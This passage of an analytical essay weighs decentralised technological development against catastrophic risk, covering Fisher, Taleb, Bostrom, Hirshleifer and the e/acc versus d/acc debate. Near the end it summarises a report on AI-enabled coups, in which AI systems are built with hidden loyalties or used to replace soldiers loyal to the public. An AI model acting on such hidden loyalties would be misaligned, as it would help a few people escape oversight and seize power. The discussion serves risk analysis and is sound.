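The covariance is positive if fitter types tend to have more of the trait, and negative if they tend to have less. Suppose the two types are products that manufacturers copy exactly, and the better seller scores 40 for safety while the other scores 60. If their fitnesses are 1.2 and 1.0, mean safety falls from 50 to 49.1 in one generation. If their fitnesses are 1.4 and 0.8, mean safety falls to 47.3, three times as far, because the variance in fitness is greater.

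Verdon has two answers to this. First, he told Fridman that customers will avoid unreliable AI products and that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, so the market will favour safe systems. That is an empirical claim about what competition selects. Second, he measures progress by an unusual standard, how much usable energy a civilisation captures, and he and bayeslord declare no particular loyalty to biological life. By that standard, whatever survives and spreads is good almost by definition. Someone who cares about human welfare has no reason, from Fisher's theorem or elsewhere, to adopt it.

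### Why organisms also reduce variance

Fisher's theorem concerns differences between types within a generation. Differences from one generation to the next have the opposite effect, because growth compounds. Suppose that a population doubles in good years and falls to 0.4 of its size in bad ones, and that the two kinds of year are equally common. Its average multiplier is 1.2, yet after one good year and one bad year it has shrunk to 0.8 of its original size. Long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, which in this case is the square root of 2 × 0.4, or about 0.89. A rival type that multiplies by 1.1 every year has a lower average and will take over. For modest fluctuations,

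geometric mean ≈ arithmetic mean − variance over time ÷ (2 × arithmetic mean).

Organisms therefore often evolve traits that give steadier results but a lower average, which biologists call bet-hedging. In 1966 the ecologist Dan Cohen analysed the standard example, desert plants that live for a single season. Suppose wet and dry years are equally common, a seed that germinates leaves four seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, and seeds that don't germinate always survive. How well a plant lineage does then depends on the share of its seeds that germinate each year.

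| Seeds that germinate | Multiplier, wet year | Multiplier, dry year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Half | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| One third | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A lineage that germinates all its seeds every year has the best average but dies out in the first dry year. A lineage whose seeds never germinate also does badly, because it never grows. The one that does best over time germinates only a third of its seeds each year. Real plants show the same pattern. In 2007 the ecologist Lawrence Venable reported that among annuals in the Sonoran Desert, the species whose success varied most from year to year left more of their seeds dormant.

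Verdon is right that variation can be a hedge, but a hedge works by making the total less variable. Because the seeds behave differently, the lineage's multiplier moves between 2 and 0.67 instead of between 4 and 0. Hedging is therefore a reason to favour diversity among trials and to avoid large swings in what happens to society as a whole. A person could consistently want a great variety of technologies and very little variance in whether civilisation survives, but Verdon conflates the two when he accuses his opponents of trying to "kill variance".

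The hedge also depends on the variants failing under different conditions. Drought kills the seedlings but spares the dormant seeds. If a fire destroyed both, the multiplier would be zero in every row of the table, so no mixture would help.

### The limit on mutation

Since selection uses up variance, a population needs mutation to replace it. But most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and a population can tolerate only so many. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out a limit in 1971. Suppose that a genome has L letters, that each copy gets any given letter wrong with probability u, and that the best version reproduces σ times as fast as its mutants. The share of copies without any error is about e^(−uL), so the best version can persist only if σ × e^(−uL) is greater than 1. That is the same as

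uL < ln σ,

where uL is the average number of errors per copy. If the best version reproduces twice as fast as the others, it can withstand up to 0.69 errors per copy. For a genome of 10,000 letters, this means no more than about one error in every 14,000 letters. Above this error threshold, copying destroys the best version faster than selection can restore it. Eigen's model is crude, since it treats all mutants as equally bad, but Shane Crotty and colleagues showed in 2001 that the drug ribavirin can make poliovirus far less infectious by raising its mutation rate.

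Verdon accepts a trade-off. He said on Manifold that a species that stays the same loses fitness as its surroundings change, while one that drifts very quickly keeps little of what it originally was. The danger of changing too fast is smaller for machines than for genomes, because engineers keep old blueprints and a failed bridge design does not erase the previous one. The danger is greater for things that people pass on mainly through practice, such as the routines of a well-run hospital. Constant reorganisation can destroy these before anybody knows whether the changes helped.

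### Can one cut off only the bad tail?

Hsu suggested to Verdon that the critics would accept as much variance as they could get, as long as the risk of things going very badly for humans was as low as possible. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because disruptive innovations are also rare, extreme events that nobody predicted, and removing the variance removes them too.

This is correct for a bell curve, whose standard deviation sets the width of both tails. But the two tails of a distribution can differ, as they must in anything antifragile. Technological development can be antifragile only if people can sometimes limit its losses without limiting its gains.

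Verdon's own example shows that an investor's losses from high variance can be limited without limiting the gains. He points to San Francisco's start-ups, whose high variance produces huge returns for investors. Those investors can tolerate the variance because limited liability means they lose, at most, what they put in, although any further losses fall on somebody else.

Verdon's reply works only if people can neither tell the good extremes from the bad ones in advance nor separate them in some other way. Even then it shows only that caution has a price. Suppose that a regulator's screening blocks a fraction b of potential catastrophes and a fraction g of potential breakthroughs. If L is the expected loss from catastrophes without screening, and G is the expected gain from breakthroughs, the screening is worthwhile when

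bL > gG.

Suppose the expected gain from breakthroughs, G, is 1,000. Screening that stops 90% of catastrophes and 10% of breakthroughs is worthwhile if the expected loss from catastrophes, L, is above about 111. If no one can tell the two apart in advance, and screening stops half of each, it is worthwhile only if L is above 1,000. Poor foresight therefore raises the expected loss needed to justify a restriction, but a large enough loss would still justify one.

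People can sometimes separate good extremes from bad ones without predicting which experiments will succeed. For example, laboratories study dangerous viruses in sealed rooms, which makes an escape less likely. Verdon himself makes distinctions in advance. He told Hsu's colleagues that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, are purely destructive. He also argued that people obsessed with bioweapons begin to explore designs close to very bad outcomes, and may end up causing the disaster they feared. If people can recognise the dangerous parts of the landscape well enough to avoid them, a regulator can recognise some of them too.

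Separation is harder for general-purpose technologies, and Verdon's reply is stronger in their case. Knowledge of how a virus infects cells can help people make a vaccine or a weapon, and an AI system that finds flaws in software is useful to both defenders and attackers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, thinks developers can still favour the good extremes by prioritising defensive technology, and he has defended this view in debate with Verdon.

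Verdon also argues that reducing one extreme risk can create another. He and Hsu reason that to prevent dangerous AI, the authorities would have to control every developer on Earth, because any country left out could go ahead alone. A body with that much power would attract people who want to abuse it. Verdon adds that a civilisation that slowed down might lack the technology to stop an asteroid. The asteroid argument is weak, because civilisation-ending impacts are so rare that a delay of a few decades would hardly change the risk. Tyranny is a more serious worry, but the danger depends on how much control a particular restriction needs. For example, governments agreed to authorise only two laboratories to keep the smallpox virus, and they did so without a world government.

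## The case against: some errors end the process of learning

Taleb himself limits the case for trial and error to trials whose errors stay small. *Trial With Small Error* (Taleb, 2013) describes a computer experiment with two imaginary people. One is intelligent and knows where he is going but does not have a convex payoff, while the other has no idea where he is going but does have one. Taleb concludes that in an uncertain world convexity matters much more than knowledge. However, the second person's advantage depends on limited losses, and his ignorance does nothing to limit them.

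Taleb's book *Antifragile* contrasts planes with banks. In a passage that appears in *Book Review* (2013), he says that a plane crash involves no other planes, so the error stays confined and people learn from it. The writer Taylor Pearson quotes a companion passage, in which each plane crash makes the next less likely, while each bank crash makes the next more likely. Both industries consist of many separate firms, so dispersed authority cannot explain the difference. Banks lend to one another, so a failing bank can bring down its lenders.

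### A precautionary principle for ruin

*The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by Taleb, Rupert Read, Raphael Douady, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam, turns this limit into a rule. The rule forbids any action that people suspect could severely harm health or the environment worldwide until science is nearly certain that it is safe, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act. Thierer uses the term "precautionary principle" for a rule that would cover any new technology. The paper calls its version "non-naive" because it would apply only if the harm could be systemic, spreading beyond those who ran the trial, and could end in ruin, a loss after which there are no further trials. It leaves everything else to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

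A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but the harm doesn't spread, and other people may cross more carefully afterwards. Taleb's group thinks progress has always come from tinkering in which mistakes are bounded like this, so they don't disagree with Hayek or Wildavsky about most innovation. They would also rather put barriers between the parts of a system than supervise each part, so that people can keep experimenting locally.

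They believe that scientists can tell whether a risk is systemic by studying how the parts of a system connect, without predicting the harm itself. If so, a regulator could apply the principle without the foresight that Hayek thought no central body could have. But a regulator who studies the connections learns only how far something can spread. A popular song can spread worldwide without ruining anyone, so the regulator still needs some reason to think that the thing spreading is dangerous.

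The principle is absolute because it treats ruin as infinitely bad. It measures harm as the total destruction over all the time it lasts, and ruin lasts forever. Any chance of ruin, however small, then outweighs any finite benefit. But by the same measure, a benefit that lasts forever, such as the eradication of smallpox, would also be infinite. And if every action has some minute chance of causing ruin, the principle forbids every action.

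They answer the second problem by arguing that some risks are practically zero, since life has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. That record is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be here to observe it if life had ended. It is safer to treat extinction as an enormous but finite loss. The condition for worthwhile screening in the argument with Verdon, bL > gG, then still applies, and a large L justifies a lot of caution, but not unlimited caution.

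### How small risks of ruin accumulate

Someone who accepts a small risk of ruin once, because it is small, has the same reason to accept it again. If each trial carries a probability p of ruin, and the trials are independent, then

chance of ruin within n trials = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a risk of 0.1% per trial, the chances are as follows.

| Trials | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
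| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

This makes the usual advantage of decentralised development a problem, because many actors can run a thousand trials sooner than one authority can, and each developer sees only the 0.1% that belongs to her own project.

The formula assumes that the risk never changes, but people may learn to reduce it. If the risk starts at 0.1% per trial and shrinks by a hundredth of its value with each one, the chance of ever being ruined is only about 9.5%, however many trials follow. A society can therefore survive repeated risks if it learns fast enough from near misses and smaller accidents.

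The trials may not be independent either. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a whole class of experiments is deadly, and otherwise all of them are harmless. A thousand experiments then carry the same 0.1% risk as one, because surviving the first proves that the rest are safe. In a less extreme case, the risk per trial, p, is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2%. The average risk on the first trial is again 0.1%, but the chance of ruin within 1,000 trials is 43%, compared with 63% if the trials are independent. The chance of ruin therefore depends on why the trials are risky.

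*The Precautionary Principle* also argues that doubt about our models should make us more cautious. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve and ruin lies five standard deviations below the mean, so the chance of ruin is 1 in 3.5 million. If the true standard deviation is equally likely to be half or one and a half times what we thought, its average is unchanged, but the chance of ruin rises to about 1 in 4,700. People who, like Verdon, think the world is too chaotic to predict therefore have some reason to fear technologies that could do unlimited harm.

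### Nuclear power and transgenic crops

Taleb and his co-authors apply their principle to two technologies and reach opposite verdicts. They accept nuclear power in many uses because scientists have studied its dangers extensively and even a bad reactor accident harms a limited region. Officials can therefore weigh costs and benefits place by place. But they would invoke the principle against nuclear power in very large quantities.

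Taleb's group would severely restrict transgenic crops, which carry genes that engineers inserted from other species. These crops can breed with wild plants, and nobody could recall a harmful gene that spread this way. In 2014 genetically modified varieties made up almost 90% of American maize and 94% of American soybeans, so a mistake would reach nearly everyone. In traditional breeding, changes start in one place and a bad variety tends to die out before it spreads. The group calls this method bottom-up tinkering and describes genetic engineering as top-down, although competing companies sell the seeds and no central authority plans them.

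Biologists have answered several of these points. Cultivated maize hardly survives unless people sow it, so it is unlikely to spread out of control. Genes also move between species in nature, and researchers reported in 2015 that cultivated sweet potatoes contain genes from soil bacteria. Taleb's group had already argued against such examples, saying that the natural transfers we see today are the few that survived long selection. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that food from genetically engineered crops was less safe than other food. This is evidence against common or severe harm to health, but it cannot rule out rare or slow effects.

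The worry about speed and uniformity is reasonable, but it applies to any variety that farmers adopt quickly over a large area. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop because most plants shared a weakness that conventional breeders had introduced. Limiting how much land one variety may occupy would address this danger more directly than restricting one method of making varieties.

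The burden of proof may also be impossible to meet. Taleb's group says that a systemic change needs a very long history before the absence of harm counts for much, but nobody can build up that history without making the change. Isolated test plots can supply part of the evidence. If only worldwide use could supply the rest, the principle amounts to a permanent ban, and its supporters should defend it as one.

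### Bostrom on trial and error

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some dangers can't be managed by trial and error. He defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People learned to live with poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics because these kept happening and enough people survived to adjust. No one could adjust after an existential disaster, so humanity has to foresee it and pay to prevent it. Bostrom adds that markets will probably provide too little prevention, because it protects everybody whether or not they pay.

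This reverses Wildavsky's preference for resilience over anticipation, but it doesn't answer his complaint that people anticipate badly. Theory can sometimes replace a trial that nobody could survive, but it can also be wrong, and two examples in Bostrom's later work show how serious that problem is. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new type of hydrogen bomb would yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first.

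More adventurous critics doubt that total ruin is likely. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) argues that a disaster is much more likely to kill a substantial part of humanity than all of it. Another IEET essay holds that people lack the power to annihilate themselves but can recover from their mistakes. Survivors could learn from a partial disaster, but that is a poor defence of an experiment that could kill a billion people.

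### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) includes such partial disasters. He counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's people die, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. His argument therefore no longer requires that learning be impossible, only that the harm suffered in order to learn be too great.

He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can draw balls but cannot put them back. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three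 features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No world body can reliably solve problems of cooperation between states when vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but nobody knew this until physicists investigated. If one person in a million were willing and able to destroy a city, the world would have about 8,000 such people. Punishment would not deter them all, and persuading half of them to change their minds would still leave 4,000.

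He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Imagined example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even people who cooperated well would go ahead with it | A physics experiment converts the Earth into "strange matter" |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from household materials |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to use a destructive technology | A Cold War in which whoever strikes first is safe |
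| 2b | Very many people profit from slight harms that add up | Global warming of 15°C or 20°C instead of 3°C |

Decentralised development matters most for types 1 and 2b, which get worse as more people acquire the technology. It matters less for type 2a, since two governments with complete control over their own laboratories could still destroy each other. A central authority offers no protection against type 0 unless it is more careful than everybody else, because by definition even a well-coordinated world would make the same mistake. The hypothesis therefore supports restricting access to certain capabilities much more strongly than it supports having one body run research.

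Bostrom does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also acknowledges that the urn exaggerates our ignorance. The balls might have textures that give clues to their colour, in which case inventors could avoid particular lines of research without stopping the rest. Strings might also connect the balls, so that pulling out one drags others along. A harmless invention may then bring a dangerous one closer, or bring the defence against it.

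For type 1, Bostrom considers extremely effective policing. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a neck device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers watch whatever it flags. He estimates that if this cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that he calls such surveillance necessary only for certain black balls, such as a weapon with which one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, though people often read him as recommending it for every danger. Governments could respond to a worse form of global warming, for example, by finding and penalising polluters afterwards.

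Bostrom also lists the dangers. Despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, and a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try an alternative. By his 2002 definition, a permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, so someone who fears ruin cannot treat the surveillance as the safe option. That person has to compare the chance of such a tyranny with the chance that a black ball exists and that nothing milder would stop it. Bostrom estimates neither and leaves the verdict open.

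### The unilateralist's curse

Widespread freedom to act can cause harm even if everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing the design of a dangerous virus. Each member judges independently whether the step would do more good than harm. If it would really do harm, one person's overestimate is enough for it to happen. With N people who each have a probability p of making that error,

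chance that somebody acts = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If 50 people each have an independent 1% chance of taking a step, the chance that at least one of them takes it is about 39.5%. The formula has the same form as the one for accumulated ruin, but N is the number of people considering a single step, so the risk builds up without anyone repeating it. The most optimistic person decides for everybody, much as the highest bidder in an auction tends to be someone who has overestimated the prize. In 1859 many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and the grazier Thomas Austin released some because he thought a few could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed farmland over large areas.

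The curse applies to vetoes as well as to releases. Suppose a project's true value is −1 and each of five people misjudges it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Each has a 16% chance of thinking it good, so if any one of them can release it, the chance that somebody does is 58%. If the project's true value is +1 and each of the five has a veto, the chance that somebody wrongly blocks it is also 58%. A majority vote would go wrong only about 3% of the time in either case. The model therefore counts equally against letting anyone release anything and giving every objector a veto.

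Voting is one of several remedies Bostrom and colleagues discuss. Another is for each person to require a larger expected benefit before acting, because she should expect her choice to be decisive only when the others are less optimistic. In 1974 American microbiologists did something similar to a vote when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They resumed under common guidelines after a conference at Asilomar in 1975.

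*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong essay, makes the historical case against conformity. Ignaz Semmelweis urged doctors to wash their hands when most rejected the idea, and Harriet Tubman helped slaves escape when the law forbade it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that conformity might not have improved history overall. They suggest that people in the past deferred too much to authority, so a bias towards acting alone may have been a useful correction. They also suspect that we remember mavericks' successes better than their failures.

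The examples support freedom to dissent, but few resemble the release of a virus. If Semmelweis had been wrong, some doctors would have wasted time washing their hands. Slave owners' disagreement with Tubman did not come from random errors about the common good, so the model does not describe her case. One commenter on the essay proposes that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would keep the benefit of independent judgement where a wrong action could not be reversed.

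### Keeping the best or suffering the worst

Parallel trials are valuable because society can keep the best result. The economist Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed two ways individual contributions can combine into something everyone shares. Under a best-shot rule, everyone gets the level of the highest contribution, as when one laboratory's vaccine protects the whole world. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets the level of the lowest, as when landowners along a coast each build a section of a sea wall and the lowest section determines whether the land floods.

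Hirshleifer studied how much effort people make, but the same rules apply to the quality of designs. As before, suppose that quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 50.

| What society gets | 10 trials, σ = 10 | 10 trials, σ = 20 | 100 trials, σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best design | 65 | 81 | 100 |
| The average design | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The worst design | 35 | 19 | 0 |

Whatever makes the search more productive, including independence between the designs, also makes its worst result more dangerous.

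Most technologies follow neither rule perfectly. Let b be the value to society of each extra point in the quality of the best design, and h the cost of each point that the worst design loses. For a bell curve, a wider spread then changes the expected outcome by

(b − h) × eₙ × (increase in σ).

More variance is beneficial when b exceeds h and harmful when h exceeds b. With bread recipes, h is close to zero because nobody has to eat the worst loaf. With viruses that could escape and start a pandemic, h may be far larger than b. Both terms can apply to the same laboratories, because the world benefits from the best vaccine they develop and suffers from the worst leak. Sealed rooms reduce h without reducing b by much, so containment can make a wide search acceptable again.

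A threshold for ruin makes the change much more abrupt. Suppose that developers try 100 designs, and that any design below 10 would kill everyone. Raising σ from 10 to 20 improves the expected best design from 75 to 100, but it also raises the chance that at least one design is fatal from about 0.3% to about 90%.

Hirshleifer's results on incentives are more comforting. People contribute too little to a shared good when they can rely on others, and he found that this problem is worse under the best-shot rule, where one person's success makes everyone else's effort unnecessary, and milder under the weakest-link rule, where nobody can make up for another's neglect. Harrison and Hirshleifer strongly confirmed the prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. A developer who shares fully in a disaster thus has some reason to be careful. But that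 reason weakens if she doubts the danger or stands to gain a great deal personally, and one such developer can be enough to cause the disaster.

### When caution is the greater risk

A ban can also lead to ruin, if it blocks something that people need for their defence. Suppose that a technology carries a one-off risk of ruin of 0.1%, and that it would reduce an existing risk from 0.01% a year to 0.005%. After 20 years the reduction has paid for the initial risk, and from then on the society that refused the technology is in more danger. For small risks, the general condition for going ahead is

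one-off risk < yearly reduction in risk × number of years.

Trying to avoid ruin above all else doesn't settle the choice here, because both options carry some risk of ruin. Bostrom describes a similar dilemma. If the American physicists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and ten more years of study could have settled the question, they would have wanted to wait. But they would also have feared that Nazi Germany wouldn't wait. Bostrom rejects a halt to all technological development, partly because he thinks permanent stagnation would also be an existential catastrophe.

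The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more broadly that a strong precautionary principle would forbid every option, because regulation and inaction carry risks just as new technologies do. In his view, people find the principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks, partly from what he calls a "false belief that nature is benign". Taleb's group replies that he fails to separate local harm from global ruin, and that its argument relies on nature's long record of survival, not on its being benign. The reply works for most everyday choices, since neither crossing the road nor staying at home endangers humanity.

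It works less well for large choices about technology, where both sides can describe a path to ruin. *The Precautionary Principle* requires only a suspected risk, with no minimum probability. An opponent of genetic engineering can suspect an ecological collapse, and a supporter can suspect that without it a crop disease will one day cause a worldwide famine. Taleb and his co-authors dismiss the famine argument as no better than urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and they point to simpler remedies, such as burning less maize as fuel. That reply is fair if the simpler remedies are sufficient, but judging whether they are requires evidence about food supply, and the principle was supposed to make such evidence unnecessary.

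They generally advise removing the source of a danger instead of adding a new technology to control it, because the new technology may create its own systemic risks. This is sensible when people can stop doing what causes the danger, but it is of little use against a new virus that arises in nature or a weapon that another country has already built.

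## The middle position: spread capability, but favour defence

Some writers accept both that unrestrained development could end in ruin and that the power needed to prevent ruin could end in tyranny. They want powerful technology to stay in many hands and defences to advance faster than weapons. Vitalik Buterin has developed this position most fully. He calls it d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, where "differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others.

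In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agrees with e/acc that delaying technology does serious harm. He points to a century of rising life expectancy, in which even the world wars appear only as temporary dips. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that companies pursuing profit will not find the best directions by themselves.

### Defence and decentralisation

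Buterin calls a technology defensive if it helps people protect themselves more than it helps them harm others. He looks for such technologies in four areas.

| Area | Danger | Examples of defence |
|---|---|---|
| Large physical threats | Invasion, loss of supplies | Solar panels and batteries that keep a town running |
| Biology | Epidemics | Air filters, monitoring of waste water, vaccines with published recipes |
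| Computing | Hacking | Secure chips, mathematical proofs that a program works as intended |
| Information | Deception | Public notes that correct misleading posts, prediction markets |

Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that defence and decentralisation depend on each other. Communities can govern themselves without a powerful protector where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, but where attack is easy he expects constant fighting until the strongest party takes over. Conversely, a defence that one authority controls protects people only while that authority is competent and well disposed, so he wants tools that work without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

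Easy defence does not always favour the weak, however. Medieval castles were excellent defences, and they helped lords dominate the peasants outside. Buterin names castles as the kind of defence he does not want. His argument therefore depends on defences being cheap enough for ordinary people to own.

Buterin and Verdon debated their programmes in March 2026. The notes to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describe e/acc as pushing progress forward as fast as possible, and d/acc as accelerating more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. They also discussed open-source software, open hardware and whether to slow AI down. Elsewhere, both oppose central control, but they disagree about steering technological development. Verdon thinks that removing the bad extremes also removes the good ones, whereas d/acc depends on people being able to favour air filters over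 weapons.

Buterin replies to e/acc that decentralisation alone may prevent a dictatorship for a while but doesn't remove the dangers of a world in which attack is easy, where there is a constant risk of catastrophe or of somebody taking permanent power by offering protection. He also rejects a general slowdown, because whoever cheats will get ahead. He grants that restraint has sometimes worked, as in the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but doesn't expect it to work forever.

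### A single point of failure

Buterin's main objection to central control is that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He notes that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization (WHO) took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. The pandemic's origin remains in dispute. The second example is stronger, because other authorities were free to disagree with the WHO. In early 2020 Japan's government was already telling people to avoid closed and crowded spaces. If one body had set every country's advice, there would have been less evidence that the advice was wrong.

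The wrong people can also gain control of a central project. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher observes that most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians, which limits what a commander can order. An automated army would remove that check. Companies and governments also need people who are willing to work for them, and automation could weaken this check.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes how a leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him, or how a developer could build hidden loyalties into systems that a government later adopts. A small group might also have sole access to AI that is unusually good at planning a coup. Rival developers make this last route harder, because other people then have comparable systems to resist with.

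Having many AI projects is good protection against a takeover, but it can increase the risk of a catastrophic accident. Suppose that each project has an independent one in ten chance of having a leader who tries to seize power. With a single project, the danger is 10%. With five, the chance that at least one leader tries is 41%, but if any three honest projects can stop the other two, the chance that an attempt succeeds is less than 1%, even if the dishonest leaders cooperate. Now suppose instead that each project has a one in ten chance of accidentally releasing a deadly virus. The other projects cannot undo a release, so the risk rises from 10% with one project to 41% with five.

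In 2024, Hadshar and Davidson weighed such effects in asking whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A merger would end racing between Western companies but might intensify the race with China. It would leave fewer sites to guard against spies but make the remaining site a more attractive target. They tentatively concluded that a merger would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power.

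Buterin also ran nine online polls asking whether people would rather let one body monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay it by ten years for everyone, and a majority chose delay in every poll. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen doubts that we can infer much about the wider public from these results, because Buterin's followers tend to want alternatives to state-run money.

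### Plural AI

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam favours more dispersal than Buterin does. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues that broad access lets defenders use AI to secure their own systems, and he hopes that people will use different companies' AIs to check one another. He thinks that competition between several laboratories is much safer than a monopoly, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would make it safer still. He also doubts that a monopoly will arise naturally, because switching language models is much easier than switching operating systems.

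In an earlier essay, *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam puts the burden of proof on those who want a single, supremely powerful AI. He says the fear of runaway AI rests on thought experiments, while the fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history. One reader replied that diversity is not automatically good, and asked him to imagine a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

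Naam's historical argument is a good reason to reject a single ruler, but plural societies that divide power still forbid some things to everyone, such as owning nuclear weapons. Naam says he would change his mind if he really believed that an AI model by itself could pose "a material extinction risk". Much of his disagreement with advocates of control is therefore about the size of that risk and how much evidence people should demand before acting on it.

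Buterin worries that a balance among many AIs would not last. He told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. Suppose that one AI is 10% more capable than its rival. If both double every year, the leader stays 10% ahead. If better AI also does better AI research, growth might instead follow

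growth per year = k × capability²,

where k is a constant. By the time the rival has improved tenfold, the leader has improved a hundredfold and is eleven times as capable. Naam's point about switching does not remove this danger, because customers who can leave a company easily do not thereby help its competitors to catch up in research.

### Many centres under shared rules

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric governance, an arrangement between a single controller and none, in which many centres make their own decisions within shared rules. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police departments in American cities and found that the best size for an authority depended on the task. Small and medium-sized departments generally did better at patrolling and answering calls, while larger organisations could run crime laboratories more efficiently.

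Ostrom later described communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and fisheries for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, no one could send more cows to the common summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The villagers made the rules, and a local official fined anyone who broke them. In Ostrom's successful cases, members usually watched one another closely, started with small penalties and had an inexpensive way to settle disputes.

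A similar arrangement for technology could leave most design decisions to companies and universities, while bodies with wider authority dealt with dangers that cross borders. But it would be harder to enforce than the rules of a shared pasture, because inspecting a private laboratory is harder than counting a neighbour's cows. Starting with a small penalty also wouldn't work for an offence that could kill millions the first time.

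### Liability and a pause button

In his 2023 essay, Buterin said little about how to slow dangerous work. Critics concerned with AI safety objected that strong AI might arrive within a few years, before anyone could build enough defences. Buterin found this the most compelling argument against his essay, and in 2025 he proposed two ways to restrain the most dangerous AI.

He would first make people liable for the harm that AI does. He prefers to hold users liable because they decide what to do with a system, but many of them could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. He also suggests making owners liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a disaster, which would give hospitals, laboratories and data centres a reason to protect themselves.

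Liability suits a decentralising programme because it lets people start projects without permission and does not depend on predicting which technology will cause harm. But courts have little power over armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

If liability proved too weak, he would add a "soft pause". Large AI chips would run only if they received a signature every week from each of three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. In an emergency, withholding the signatures would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. The scheme would not affect consumer devices. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the three bodies could not exempt a favoured company or army.

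The soft pause is not decentralised development in the strict sense, which requires that nobody can forbid a project in advance. Unlike a licensing system, though, it lets the signatories stop everyone but not choose who goes ahead, which removes much of the reason for companies to bribe them. However, any one of the three bodies can cause a shutdown by refusing to sign. If each had an independent 5% chance per year of refusing without good cause, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about 14% a year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce that to less than 1%, but a justified pause would then need two bodies to refuse.

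Buterin regards both measures as temporary. He expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, so a pause is valuable only if people use the time to build defences.

### The dispute over pacing AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing" AI before an emergency occurs, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* explains pacing as intentionally slowing the development of AI's capabilities to allow time for precautions.

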